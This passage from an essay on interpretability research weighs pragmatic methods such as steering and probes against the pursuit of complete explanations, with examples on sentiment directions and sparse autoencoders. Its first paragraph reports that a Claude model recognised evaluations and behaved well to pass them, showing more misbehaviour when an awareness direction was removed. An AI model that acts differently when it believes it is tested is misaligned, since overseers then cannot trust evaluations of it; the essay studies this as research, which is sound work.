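The team also describes a success at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and behaved as ethically as it could to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda (2025) stresses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore advises researchers to begin with prompting,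 steering, probes or the model's written reasoning, and to develop more complex methods only if those fail.

One reader objected that important science often comes from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. The team allows exploration but recommends limiting its time and validating the results on a proxy task. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that such tests will select the wrong work. Methods that look inside a model require extra resources, and if they must compete with methods that don't, only those that improve a score will survive, whether or not they produce understanding.

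Usefulness also depends on other criteria. The 8 per cent figure is evidence of hidden misbehaviour only if subtracting the direction did not itself cause the misbehaviour. This is a causal question, and researchers need control directions to answer it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the related point that a test of usefulness can give false positives if it has no null model or measure of uncertainty.

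### Which disagreements are real

Many apparent disagreements about the sentiment direction disappear once we state which question each result answers. Tigges and colleagues mainly asked whether one direction controls whether a model treats a text as positive or negative, while Du and colleagues asked how much of the whole difference between matched texts one direction covers. Their respective answers, "much of the control" and "17 to 30 per cent of the difference", are compatible, though they come from different models. Decoding and ablation also answer different questions. A null model complements the other criteria, because all the numerical scores need such a comparison.

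Two explanations really conflict when they predict different results for the same experiment. Suppose Pythia 2.8B processes "John hates parties," and later has to predict how John feels about an invitation. It might attend to "hates", or it might already have stored the sentiment at the comma. Tigges and colleagues tested these explanations by swapping activations while holding the model's attention patterns fixed. Swapping the whole phrase reduced the logit difference by 75 per cent, swapping the words without the comma reduced it by 38 per cent, and swapping only the comma reduced it by 37 per cent. Neither explanation is right by itself, and accepting more than one kind of explanation would not change that.

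Researchers also disagree about what good reconstruction and sparsity scores show. Equally good SAEs find different features, and anyone who treats a good score as evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features must explain why, while someone who wants only a compact description of the activations does not have to.

Realists and pluralists disagree less in practice than in principle. Both can reject an explanation that makes false predictions and accept accurate descriptions at several levels. They would still differ over two explanations at the same level that made the same predictions for every possible intervention, but no experiment on the network could settle that disagreement.

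The dispute between pragmatists and those who want complete explanations is mainly about where to spend effort. It depends partly on people's goals and partly on whether humans can understand most of what a large network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that they can and consider this a precondition for the field's success, but do not argue that it is true. The DeepMind team thinks near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach, but does not rule out achieving it with more time and investment.
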